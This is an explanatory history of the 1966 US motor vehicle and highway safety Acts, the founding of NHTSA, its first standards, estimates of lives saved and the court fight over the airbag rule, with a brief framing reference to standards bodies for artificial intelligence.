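# The 1966 US auto safety Acts, the founding of NHTSA and the comparison with AI standards bodies

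## Voluntary car safety standards and the passage of the 1966 Acts

On 9 September 1966 President Lyndon B. Johnson signed two laws to reduce deaths on American roads. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car sold in the country. Until then, carmakers had mostly decided for themselves how safe to make their cars. The Highway Safety Act required each state to run a safety programme for its roads and drivers. The agency responsible for the vehicle standards has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. The episode interests people outside the car industry because anyone who proposes a standards body for a new technology, such as artificial intelligence, has to choose between voluntary and mandatory rules.

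Road deaths had risen every year since 1961. The Federal Highway Administration, in *The Changing Federal Role* (2024), counts 38,091 deaths in 1961, 47,700 in 1964 and more than 49,000 in 1965. An increase in driving explains only part of the rise, because deaths per 100 million vehicle miles also went up, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964.

### Kinds of standard

A voluntary standard is a technical rule that an industry or professional body writes and that manufacturers have no legal duty to follow. Even if engineers agree on how strong a seat belt should be, a carmaker can build a weaker one or leave belts out. A mandatory standard is one that government sets and that a product must meet before anyone can legally sell it.

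Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A performance standard states the result a product must achieve in a test and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. For example, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA, aircraft seat belts had to hold a load of 3,000 pounds, and in 1953 Colorado's medical society asked carmakers to fit belts that met the same test. A design standard prescribes the part or construction, such as a rule that every automatic gear selector must run in the order P-R-N-D-L. Time magazine reported in April 1966 that carmakers' greatest fear was a law letting bureaucrats tell Detroit's stylists how to design cars.

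Much of the 1966 argument was about crashworthiness, meaning how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. Unlike good brakes, which help a driver avoid a crash, a steering column that collapses on impact helps the driver survive one. A 1966 essay in the same magazine, *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, attributed a fifth of deaths among car occupants to impalement on the steering wheel, and another three-fifths to people hitting the instrument panel, roof or windshield or being thrown from the car.

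### Who set the rules before 1966

Most technical standards for cars came from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body whose committees drew on engineers from the car companies. In *Tribute to American Heroes William Haddon and Henry Wakeland*, Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, credits Wakeland, a safety engineer, with showing that SAE "simply did not issue any" standards where General Motors (GM) and others wanted none, as in crashworthiness.

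Nader lists no particular refusals there, and he was hardly neutral. The gap itself is easier to confirm than the motive. Ronan found that seat belts still had no consistent set of standards in 1955. Olmstead's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* summarises the Senate Commerce Committee's finding that safety door latches became standard equipment only ten years after engineers had shown them to be desirable and feasible. Perhaps the fairest verdict came from Robert Brenner, an SAE member who was also deputy director of the new federal safety bureau. In *Some Trends and Views on New Car and Used Car Safety Performance* (1968), he granted to fellow engineers that cars had become much safer in design, but said that voluntary standards had not brought them "anywhere near" what existing technology allowed.

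The states had legal power over vehicles but used it unevenly. More than half had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's study of the Senate investigation that preceded the Acts, *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). In 1958 Congress cleared the way for a Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, through which member states could agree on common equipment rules. A majority of states had joined by early 1966. Nader dismissed the commission as a needless layer between the states and Washington, and pointed out that a foundation with car-industry funding was paying to promote it. But state action did sometimes work. Howard Pyle, head of the National Safety Council, a private body that ran safe-driving campaigns, credited the industry's decision to fit belts mainly to state seat-belt laws.

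Federal law was narrower still. Congress passed acts on hydraulic brake fluid in 1962 and seat belts in 1963, but both covered only the quality of products on sale. Seat belts sold in shops had to meet the standard, but carmakers did not have to install them. The Department of Commerce resisted even the brake-fluid bill because it thought the states were better placed to regulate. Kenneth Roberts, the Alabama congressman behind the bill, told a Commerce official that he was "getting tired of introducing bills" only to have the department oppose them.

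Roberts had more success with an August 1964 law that barred federal agencies from buying cars without the safety devices prescribed by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. In June 1965, GSA published 17 requirements for 1967 models, including seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards, dual brakes and the P-R-N-D-L gear order. But GSA bought only about 60,000 cars a year, well under 1 per cent of the 9.3 million US-made cars that Americans bought.

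Nader also charged that GSA had let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers, and that the result amounted to the government approving options already in the catalogue. Time agreed that the manufacturers' association had persuaded GSA to soften the list, but said GSA had still won better steering columns, padding and door latches. Pyle told senators that the GSA list was improving all cars. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut answered that the companies would not have accepted some of the items if they had not been summoned to testify.

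No federal standard covered the steering column, doors or body of a car sold to a private buyer, and federal law did not require companies to tell owners about defects.

### The arguments of 1966

The manufacturers held that drivers and road conditions caused most accidents, and that training, enforcement and better highways would do more good than federal vehicle standards. GM's president, John Gordon, had argued this in a 1961 speech against "amateur engineers" who imagined that cars could be made virtually crashproof. He said it was a mixture of "defeatism and wishful thinking" to stop teaching drivers and rely on making collisions harmless. The Automobile Manufacturers Association added that recognised performance standards already existed, so federal ones would duplicate them at needless expense. State motor vehicle administrators warned of "stagnation" among designers. If government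 had to act, the companies preferred that the states do so together, through their commission.

Carmakers also doubted that customers would pay for safety. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, told a questioner that ["Styling sells cars and safety does not."] But when Ford advertised safety features on its 1956 models, one new-car buyer in seven ordered seat belts, far more than the company had expected, Ronan found. GM opposed the campaign and Ford soon dropped it. Some buyers clearly wanted safety features, but six in seven did not order belts, which is a reason to doubt that demand alone would have put them in every car.

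Nader assumed that drivers would keep making mistakes. He told Ribicoff's subcommittee in February 1966 that people look out of the window or drink, and that they and whoever they hit need a "second line of defense" in the form of a crashworthy car. He put the vehicle first because protection is more reliable when it doesn't depend on people's repeated cooperation, and because engineers can prevent crash injuries before anyone fully understands what causes crashes. He also objected to a handful of companies deciding alone how long the public should wait for better brakes or fuel tanks that did not rupture.

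This case drew considerable support from a finding by the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, that almost entirely different drivers had accidents each year. Taking the repeat offenders off the road would therefore barely change the next year's total. The finding does not prove that cars were at fault, but it makes it hard to blame a reckless minority. On another point, the National Safety Council reasonably replied that Nader had neglected seat-belt use, without which better vehicle design could not be fully effective.

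Physicians had reached Nader's conclusion a decade earlier. Researchers at Cornell University reported in 1954 that people thrown from a car had more than twice the risk of significant injury, at a time when many motorists still believed it was safer to be thrown clear. That June, the American Medical Association asked manufacturers to consider fitting belts in all cars, and the American College of Surgeons followed in February 1955 with a longer list of requests, including doors that stayed shut on impact. Both groups were appealing for voluntary action, but by November 1955 a Michigan delegate, Clarence Owen, was asking the medical association to call for federal regulation. William Haddon, the physician whom Johnson later chose to run the new agency, argued that accidents were a health problem that could be addressed with the same methods as any other.

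Members of both parties in Congress complained that traffic safety got too little attention. Ribicoff, a Democrat, wanted Detroit carmakers to listen to safety engineers as closely as they did to stylists. Norris Cotton, a New Hampshire Republican, objected that the federal government spent almost as much on the safety of ducks as on traffic safety, Time reported in *Toward Safer Cars*.

### From the administration's draft to the law

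Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965, a year before there was a bill. While the administration was drafting one, a White House memo to Johnson dated 17 February 1966 reported that Henry Ford had objected to an early draft. He would be "much happier" with the current one, according to the memo, though probably not entirely satisfied (published by the Eno Center for Transportation, 2016).

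The version that went to Congress on 2 March left the Secretary of Commerce a great deal of discretion. According to Johnson's message, in the Congressional Record's *Transportation* (1966), the Secretary would first determine safety performance criteria for vehicles and their parts. If he found voluntary standards unsatisfactory after two years, he "would be authorized", but not required, to prescribe mandatory ones and to ban the sale of new vehicles that failed them. The administration expected Congress to find even this too strong, but Ribicoff complained that no standard could take effect before the 1970 models. He asked whether the country would watch 50 million new cars leave the assembly lines without any safety regulation.

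Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published on 30 November 1965, was by then part of the debate, though it drew little notice at first, according to the Levin Center. It opened by arguing that the 1960 to 1963 models of GM's Chevrolet Corvair tended to lose grip at the rear and roll over. The rest of the book attacked the traffic safety establishment for using money from carmakers and insurers to teach the public to blame drivers. The National Safety Council protested that car and related companies supplied little more than 14 per cent of its spending on traffic programmes, and that only 13 of its 201 directors worked for carmakers.

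In early March 1966 newspapers and magazines reported that GM had hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. Ribicoff suspected an attempt to intimidate a Senate witness and summoned GM's president, James Roche, who apologised at a nationally televised hearing on 22 March. Nader's book became a bestseller. According to Helen Kahn of the trade paper *Automotive News*, quoted by the Federal Highway Administration, the companies first wanted no bill at all, then favoured discretionary powers with the states setting standards, and after the bad headlines asked the House for mandatory standards. The affair probably ended the industry's best chance of a weak law, but it did not create the demand for a strong one, since senators were already attacking the discretionary powers in the draft bill the week before Roche appeared.

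*Traffic safety* (1966) records seven days of Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 16 March and 6 April. John Bugas of Ford, speaking for the manufacturers, proposed that the industry police itself through a board of four car-company presidents and an outside chairman. He said that fear of antitrust prosecution had kept the companies from pooling safety information. Donald Turner, the government's antitrust chief, replied by letter that the law had not barred cooperation on safety devices, and that his department was investigating the companies for cooperating to suppress emission controls. Jimmy Hoffa, the Teamsters' leader, warned that if minimum standards were left to somebody's discretion, "there wouldn't be any standards". *Time* reported that the White House would now gladly accept a mandatory bill.

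The industry then focused on who would write the standards. It wanted the federal government to work through the states' equipment commission, but the Justice Department objected that this would let the industry largely decide when to introduce new safety devices. George Romney, governor of Michigan and a former head of American Motors, asked for the states to have the final say in enforcement. Johnson refused to accept a different standard in each state. He was more accommodating on roads and drivers. In his *Remarks to Members of the Governors' Conference Subcommittee on Traffic Safety* (1966), he told governors that the ultimate responsibility for highway safety would "rest back home".

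The committee's main change was to require the Secretary to issue safety standards, which had been left to his discretion. Interim standards were due by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later. The Senate passed this version by 76 to 0 on 24 June, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*89th Congress > Senate > Vote 335*). The House strengthened the bill further by adding standards for used vehicles and including trucks and buses that the Interstate Commerce Commission already regulated. It passed its version by 371 to 0 on 17 August. On 31 August, the House voted 365 to 0 to accept the final text agreed with the Senate, which generally kept the stronger House provisions. Some accounts give this later count as the House vote on the bill. The states' commission kept only a right to be consulted. The companion highway bill passed the House by 318 to 3.

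*Automotive News* announced that a tough law had stripped the industry of its freedom, while Bugas called the result "constructive legislation". When Johnson signed both bills in the White House Rose Garden on 9 September, he began by saying that 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend, while 614 people had died on American highways. The LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966) also records his figures of 50,000 road deaths in the previous year and more than 1.5 million since the century began.

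## What the Acts required, the first standards and the founding of NHTSA

### The vehicle Act

The vehicle Act left the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules but limited what they could be. Each Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) had to be "practicable", meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be "stated in objective ..." (section 103(a)). A standard set a minimum level of performance. Objective terms matter because a company needs to know before it builds a car whether the car will pass. It can test a steering column against a limit on measured force, but not against a requirement that the column be "reasonably safe". The agency later lost court cases over the "objective terms" requirement.

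The word "practicable" left more room for argument, and the Act gave no formula for weighing costs against lives. Albaum quotes both committee reports on the word in *Safety Sells* (2005), a history of airbag regulation that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported. The House committee wanted the Secretary to consider technological ability and economic factors. The Senate committee called safety "the overriding consideration" but also expected him to consider cost, feasibility and lead time (the time a factory needs to prepare for a change).

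A new standard normally had to take effect between 180 days and one year after the Secretary issued it. Anyone it would harm had 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it (section 105), so a carmaker could contest a standard without first breaking it.

Once a federal standard was in force, it preempted state standards, so no state could keep or adopt a different one for "the same aspect of performance" (section 103(d)). If the federal rule limited the force that a steering column could exert on a driver, a state could not set a lower limit for cars on general sale, although it could demand more of the cars it bought for its own use. States could still regulate matters that no federal standard covered. Meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability (section 108(c)), so an injured driver could still sue.

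Manufacturers sold cars under a system of self-certification, without government approval before sale. Section 114 required the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle met all the standards and to fix a permanent label to it. Federal officials could enter factories and inspect records to check compliance (section 112). Selling a car that failed a standard carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per vehicle, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations (section 109). A company reached the cap at 400 cars, so on a run of 100,000 the maximum penalty was $4 a car. The government could also ask a court to stop sales, which was probably a greater threat to a large manufacturer.

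The Act also covered defects in cars that met every standard. A manufacturer that found a safety defect had to notify the first buyer by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and the repair needed (section 113). If the manufacturer disputed the defect, the Secretary could hear its case and then order it to send the notice, but could not order it to pay for the repair. The manufacturer had to buy back or fix defective cars still in dealers' hands, but only had to notify private owners. In 1974 Congress gave the agency power to order recalls, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), a history from an organisation linked to Nader. The 1974 amendments also required manufacturers to remedy defects free of charge.

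### The Highway Safety Act

The companion law dealt with roads and drivers, which were traditionally the states' business. The Secretary set uniform standards for state safety programmes in areas such as driver licensing, accident records, vehicle inspection and emergency services. The states then passed and enforced the laws. Congress authorised $67 million to help pay for state and community programmes in the first year. A state without an approved programme could lose these grants and, from the start of 1969, 10 per cent of its federal highway aid, as Albaum explains.

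Federal officials thus had direct authority over carmakers but could influence drivers only through financial leverage over the states. For example, Haddon wanted every motorcyclist to wear a helmet. He could not order riders to do so, but he could propose helmet laws as part of the standard for an approved state programme. The Secretary of Transportation issued the first group of programme standards in June 1967.

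### Haddon and the public health approach

Haddon was 40 when Johnson nominated him and had spent ten years in New York State's health department. Time reported that carmakers considered him fair-minded and reasonable, although he had often criticised Detroit's safety standards.

In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, Haddon credited much of his approach to a former pilot named De Haven, who had survived a serious crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet. It suggested that the body can survive very large impacts if it is "properly packaged". Preventing crashes was therefore only one way to prevent deaths. Haddon divided the problem into three phases and looked for measures that would work in each.

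| Phase | Vehicle measures | Road, driver and community measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash: what makes a crash more likely | Brakes, lights | Driver licensing, action on drunk driving |
| Crash: what determines the injuries | Seat belts, door latches, steering columns | Motorcycle helmets, roadside poles that break away |
| Post-crash: what determines survival afterwards | Fuel tanks that do not spill | Trained ambulance crews, emergency communications |

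The numbering of the federal standards still follows this scheme, with the 100 series for the pre-crash phase, the 200 series for the crash and the 300 series for the post-crash phase. Haddon also made a grid, now known as the Haddon matrix, with the phases along one side and the driver, the vehicle and the environment along the other.

He estimated that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone who hit its interior, and that one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. Before vaccines, he noted, fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed polio virus developed the clinical disease, yet society had treated polio as a hazard to eliminate. His car estimates depended on assumptions about how long vehicles lasted and how often they crashed, but they made it hard to argue that crashes were too rare for designers to plan for.

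At Haddon's confirmation hearing on 13 October 1966, Warren Magnuson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Commerce, kept asking what he would do. The committee's *Jones, Baum, and Haddon Nominations* (1967) records Haddon's reply that he first needed money and staff, since the agency was "existing on charity" and personnel borrowed from other offices. When Haddon said that some questions needed more study, Magnuson, who wanted action, told him, "We have a warehouse full of studies." Haddon promised to meet the deadlines in both Acts.

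Magnuson also read out a newspaper report that Chrysler had dropped disc brakes as standard equipment on its large station wagons to cut the price by an average of $97. Haddon agreed that buyers should know about the change, but said the first question was how well the car braked, not which design it used. The new standards were likewise supposed to regulate performance rather than design.

### The first standards

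The agency received its first operating funds in mid-November 1966 and published its proposals in the Federal Register (1966), the government's official journal, on 3 December. By 1 January Haddon had 64 employees, although his budget allowed for 440. Many of the 64 had secretarial jobs, and 26 were on loan from other agencies. He issued the final standards on 31 January 1967, the last day the Act allowed.

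Accounts differ on how many first standards there were. Time counted 23 on the preliminary list, while the Center for Study of Responsive Law gives 19 for both the proposals and the final set. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) lists 22 original standards for passenger cars, two of them on tyres. That list does not include head restraints, although GSA had a standard for them. They became mandatory only with a later group of standards.

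Few of the rules were new. Of the 22 that Bunch and Kubacki list, 15 came from GSA's requirements, two from SAE standards and one from both. The others included a glass standard from another private standards body and a seat-belt rule based on existing industry practice. Only the standard for wheel nuts and discs had no supporting research, and the industry still called it frivolous a decade later.

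Manufacturers nevertheless objected strongly to the proposals. Henry Ford II used a mocked-up car at a press conference to argue that compliance was impossible. He called many of the standards "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible" and said that if the company could not meet them, "we'll have to close down". In 1977 he said on television, "We wouldn't have safety without the law."

Ford's written comments, which Bunch and Kubacki reprint, were more specific. The proposals were to take effect on 1 September 1967, seven months after the final rules were due. But Ford needed sample parts for its 1968 models by April or May, so in practice it had three or four months. Without time for a redesign, its engineers would have to bolt on extra parts, which would add weight and cost. Ford also complained that the drafting was vague. It had to make six assumptions about what the proposed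 rule on interior padding meant before it could judge whether its cars would comply.

Ford also argued that the proposed rule on seat anchorages would be unlawful. Congress had told the Secretary to base the initial standards on existing ones, but the rule required far more strength than current designs provided. Ford's argument was a reasonable reading of section 103(h), which left major improvements for the "new and revised" standards due a year later.

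Haddon made some of the changes the manufacturers wanted, and the start date moved to 1 January 1968. The delay was a real concession because carmakers begin building each year's models the previous autumn, so the first 1968 cars did not have to meet the standards. The industry challenged the interior padding standard in court after it was issued, and the agency dropped it and worked out a replacement with the companies. According to Time, carmakers said nothing publicly about the final package but felt "a private sense of relief".

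Safety advocates thought Haddon had given in to the manufacturers. Nader and his colleagues complained that the standards merely reflected what the manufacturers wanted. William Stieglitz, a safety engineer who had worked on New York State's plans for a safe car, resigned as a consultant to the agency in protest. Haddon replied that the Act limited him to reasonable and practicable rules, and that the evidence then available would not support stricter ones.

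Haddon had a good defence for the January deadline. He could hardly have tested new designs in ten weeks with a borrowed staff, and the Act told him to start from existing standards. According to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, Nader himself had insisted on using the GSA requirements as a basis because they were the most advanced available. The advocates' complaint is stronger against the softening of the proposals, since the agency had already judged the stricter versions feasible.

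The seat belt rule required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts elsewhere. Albaum calls this plainly a design standard, because it named the device to be fitted. The agency admitted that some of its rules had "design overtones", and explained that researchers did not yet know enough to state in general terms what forces a restraint could safely apply to the body.

In August 1967 General Motors produced crash films in which unbelted rear passengers flew forward and struck the heads of people in front wearing shoulder belts. Haddon asked for evidence from real crashes. Volvo, which had fitted shoulder belts since 1959, sent a study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden. No belt wearers in the study died below 60 mph, but unbelted occupants died at speeds as low as 12 mph. Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but General Motors had offered only a staged test, and the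 shoulder belt requirement stayed in place.

### The steering column rule

The steering column is an example of an engineering idea that became a legal requirement. In older cars the column was a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub. In a frontal crash the driver was thrown against it, and the collapsing front of the car could also push it back towards him. *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Passenger Car Steering* (Kahane, 1981) traces the remedy to a General Motors division that began work in 1959 on a column that would absorb energy as it shortened under load. An early version, an aluminium tube that turned inside out, did poorly in tests. A later one used a metal mesh that crumpled section by section.

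In December 1965 SAE published a method for testing such columns, but set no limit that a column had to meet. GSA added limits in 1966 for the cars that the government bought. Haddon's agency then applied them, with no significant changes, to all new passenger cars, through two standards:

- **Standard 203** protects the driver from the column. A torso-shaped block weighing about 80 pounds strikes the steering wheel at 15 mph, and the force must not exceed 2,500 pounds.
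- **Standard 204** keeps the column away from the driver. The car hits a barrier at 30 mph, and the top of the column must not move back more than 5 inches.

The numbers in Standard 203 make it almost impossible for a rigid column to pass. At 15 mph, or 22 feet per second, the block carries about 600 foot-pounds of energy. The average force needed to stop it is that energy divided by the stopping distance:

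average force = 600 foot-pounds ÷ stopping distance in feet

If the wheel and column give way by only half an inch, the average force is about 14,400 pounds. To keep the force at or below 2,500 pounds, they must give way by at least 2.9 inches. The columns manufacturers fitted were softer, with a maximum force of about 1,800 pounds, and needed to give way by 4 inches.

The standard does not say how to provide those inches. NHTSA later wrote in a letter that it had deliberately not required a collapsible column, and that some manufacturers complied with an energy-absorbing wheel rim or a crushable bellows near the hub. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had already fitted energy-absorbing columns to their domestic 1967 models. Ford's 1967 cars had only a padded hub, which did not meet the standards, so Ford had to make the biggest change of the large American companies.

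Kahane estimated that once all cars complied, the changes would prevent 1,300 deaths and 23,000 injuries needing hospital treatment each year. The changes added about $10 to the lifetime cost of a car. These figures also include better steering wheels that manufacturers introduced voluntarily at about the same time, so the two standards account for only part of the benefit. Haddon had cited preliminary research suggesting that the new columns cut drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent. Kahane's later data showed a smaller effect, with the rate of serious injury from the steering assembly in head-on impacts 39 per cent lower in cars that met the standards.

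One reason was that the test block hits an undamaged column almost straight on, while in a real crash the column may already be bent and the driver often strikes it at an angle. Columns that passed in the laboratory could jam in those conditions. The device failed to compress properly in 53 per cent of the 470 cases that Kahane could classify as a clear success or failure under a heavy load. In 1970 the agency proposed raising the test speed to 20 mph and cutting the permitted force to 1,200 pounds, but it dropped the plan after manufacturers argued that no data showed a need for it.

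Other rules have since replaced Standards 203 and 204 for some cars. In 1975 the agency exempted cars from Standard 203 if they passed a broader test of how well occupants survive a frontal crash. It did much the same for Standard 204 in June 2026, in the Federal Register rule *Reducing Applicability of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2026).

### From the Commerce Department to NHTSA

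The vehicle Act placed a National Traffic Safety Agency in the Department of Commerce. Haddon also ran the highway programme, and his early letters carry the name National Highway Safety Agency as well. When the Department of Transportation opened in 1967, the combined operation moved there and became the National Highway Safety Bureau, under the Federal Highway Administration, whose main business was building roads.

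In October 1967 the department proposed 47 more vehicle standards, 18 of them for January 1969, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bid By U.S. To Cut Road Toll*. But only six new standards were due to take effect in 1969. The new Nixon administration removed Haddon in February 1969, and his deputy, Robert Brenner, took over temporarily. Shortly before leaving, Haddon had begun public crash tests, including one in which a Plymouth wrecked a Volkswagen, but his successors stopped the tests.

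Joan Claybrook, Haddon's special assistant and later head of NHTSA, thought that the Bureau, as a small safety office inside a multi-billion-dollar road-building agency, would always get too little attention. In the Center for Study of Responsive Law's history, of which she was the lead author, she recalls advising the next director, Douglas Toms, to ask to report directly to the Secretary of Transportation. Secretary John Volpe agreed early in 1970. The Highway Safety Act of 1970, dated 31 December, put the arrangement into law and renamed the Bureau the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

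The 1970 Act raised the agency's rank but left the 1966 system of minimum standards and self-certification in place. NHTSA was still not independent of the White House, because its head reported to a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss. In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca complained to President Nixon about the agency's plan to require airbags. Nixon sided with them, and the Center for Study of Responsive Law blames his decision for delaying the airbag standard by more than a decade.

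## Whether mandatory standards worked: the cases for and against

In 1960, 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs). In 2012 the number was 21,696, although Americans drove four times as many miles. The death rate for occupants had fallen by 81 per cent, from about 4.3 to 0.8 per 100 million vehicle miles. Supporters of the 1966 Act give the federal standards much of the credit. Some economists argue that drivers cancelled out the benefit by taking more risks. Other critics think the standards could have done far more if NHTSA had not largely stopped writing ambitious ones.

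### Counting the lives saved

The main estimate comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA. Kahane started from actual deaths and calculated how many more people would have died without each safety device.

His worked example begins with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions between vehicles, in cars of 1960 design. NHTSA's evaluations found that energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut these deaths by 12.1 per cent, leaving 879. Lap and shoulder belts would have cut the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510, and frontal airbags would have cut that by another 25.3 per cent, to 381. The model runs the same sum backwards. If 381 belted drivers die in such crashes in cars with all three devices, then the number who would have died without them is:

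381 ÷ (0.747 × 0.58 × 0.879) ≈ 1,000

The devices therefore saved about 619 people. Each percentage comes from comparing vehicles built just before and just after a device was introduced, so the model does not count the same benefit twice. But nobody can identify the 619 survivors, and Kahane admits that assuming they exist involves "a leap of faith".

By this method, all the devices that NHTSA had found to save lives saved an estimated 613,501 people from 1960 through 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, energy-absorbing steering assemblies for 79,989 and frontal airbags for 42,856. A person's risk of death in the average vehicle was 56 per cent lower in 2012 than in 1960, given the same driver, roads and medical care. All other changes, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster ambulances and a smaller share of young drivers, cut the risk by 57 per cent. Better vehicles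 and these other changes contributed about equally to the 81 per cent fall.

The total does not separate the effect of the rules from what manufacturers would have done anyway. It includes lives saved by stronger door locks, which carmakers generally introduced in the 1960s under industry standards, and by devices that no rule required, such as pretensioners that tighten a belt in a crash. It also depends on how many people wear their belts. The yearly number of lives saved more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, mainly because states passed laws requiring people to wear them. Most of those belts were in the cars because of a federal standard, but the state laws, which were aimed at drivers like the measures carmakers had favoured in 1966, got people to use them.

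Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, tried to separate the effect of the standards from voluntary adoption. For each standard, they looked at the last model year in production before the government proposed it. If 30 per cent of cars that year had the device, they counted 30 per cent as voluntary in every later year and attributed the rest to the standard. By this method, the standards account for 63 per cent of the net benefits from 1968 to 2019. Even with no value placed on lost quality of life, the benefits attributed to the standards come to about $2.3 trillion, against costs of $586 billion.

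NHTSA is less careful in its publicity. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, without subtracting those prevented by equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

Annual deaths alone are a poor guide to how well the standards work. Wikipedia's *Motor vehicle fatality rate in U.S. by year* lists 32,479 deaths of all road users in 2011, the fewest since 1949, but 42,795 in 2022, even though newer and safer vehicles were replacing old ones between those years. NHTSA reported 40,990 deaths in 2023. Its early estimate for the first quarter of 2025 was 8,055 deaths, a rate of 1.05 per 100 million miles driven, compared with a rate of 5.6 in 1964.

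### Whether drivers offset the gains

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that engineers had not accounted for how drivers would respond to safer cars. People accept some risk in return for getting somewhere faster or being less attentive. If a crash becomes less dangerous to them, they may drive less carefully, which shifts some of the danger to pedestrians.

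Peltzman fitted a statistical model to annual US road death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young people and the cost of having an accident. He then used the model to project death rates from 1966 to 1972 without regulation. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required devices, so the actual rate should have been well below his projection. It was not, and Peltzman concluded that virtually all of the expected reduction in deaths had been offset. His national figures suggested that fewer occupants but more pedestrians had died, although a comparison between states did not show the same shift.

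Other researchers disputed both Peltzman's data and his model. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Haddon then headed, objected in 1977 that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians. Motorcycling was growing fast, so rider deaths could be mistaken for harm that car drivers had done to pedestrians. John Graham and Steven Garber reworked the analysis in 1984 and found that other defensible versions of the model implied that regulation had saved lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, though by considerably less than NHTSA had claimed. They found no support for the theory that belt use made people drive carelessly.

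The timing of Peltzman's study was probably a bigger problem. Many cars on the road in 1972 had been built before the standards, and Kahane estimates that safety devices prevented only about 5 per cent of potential occupant deaths that year. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in national death rates while the baby boomers were learning to drive and new interstate highways were opening. This weakens Peltzman's conclusion that the standards saved nobody, though it also suggests he was right to distrust the 20 per cent figure.

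Kahane's total cannot show whether drivers offset some of the benefit by driving less carefully, because it assumes that they would have driven the same way without the devices. Drivers might plausibly compensate for a belt they put on every day, but they are much less likely to compensate for a collapsible steering column, which most never think about. The later evidence makes a complete offset unlikely, but a partial one remains possible.

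### The airbag rule in court

Another criticism is that the agency stopped "technology forcing", which means setting safety requirements that manufacturers can meet only by developing new technology. The airbag rule was its most ambitious attempt at this.

By the early 1970s only 20 to 30 per cent of people wore lap belts, and 1 to 5 per cent wore lap and shoulder belts together. NHTSA therefore wanted "passive" restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Its March 1971 version of Standard 208 required full passive protection by August 1975. In principle any device could qualify, but the manufacturers said that only an airbag could pass. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association challenged the standard directly in a federal appeals court, as the 1966 Act allowed.

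In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit accepted most of the government's case. The manufacturers argued that the agency could require only devices that were already developed. The judges replied that this would restore the situation before 1966, when safety improved only as fast as carmakers chose. Congress had rejected an attempt by the manufacturers' association to tie the standards to the industry's pace. The agency could not demand the impossible or drive a company out of business, but it could make companies spend more on safety technology than they would have chosen.

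The court also found the rule practicable. General Motors had announced plans to put passive protection in all its 1975 cars, and Ford had begun delivering 200 cars with airbags to the insurer Allstate for a trial. In considering whether the rule met the need for safety, the judges noted that belts worked better in rollovers and multiple impacts, while airbags spread the force over more of the body and did not require occupants to remember to use them. The judges found neither clearly superior, so they left the choice to the agency.

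The rule failed the requirement of "objective terms". The court took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that instruments rather than anyone's opinion must decide the outcome. Compliance with Standard 208 depended on readings from a crash dummy, and the government had taken the dummy's specification from a recommended practice of the engineers' society SAE. That document allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces measured at the head. It also specified the chest and head too loosely.

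Two laboratories could therefore crash identical cars, each with a dummy that met the specification, and get different results. A manufacturer might pass its own test, certify the car in good faith and then fail the government's test. SAE's subcommittee had warned that the document was only a guide, because it was meant for research.

NHTSA claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was adequate, and promised a better specification later. In the meantime, it would disregard a failed government test if it concluded that differences between the dummies had caused the failure. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory" because it made compliance depend on an official's judgement. Under the court's ruling, NHTSA could require carmakers to develop a new safety device, but not the instrument for testing it as well. The court struck out the dummy specification and delayed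 the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had issued a proper specification.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant "measurable", and that the injury limits were the standard, while the dummy was only a way to check compliance. He believed the majority had indefinitely postponed a device that promised to save lives. Miller's reading of "objective" is reasonable, but the majority had the better practical argument, because a manufacturer that certifies its own cars is penalized if the government's test gives a different result.

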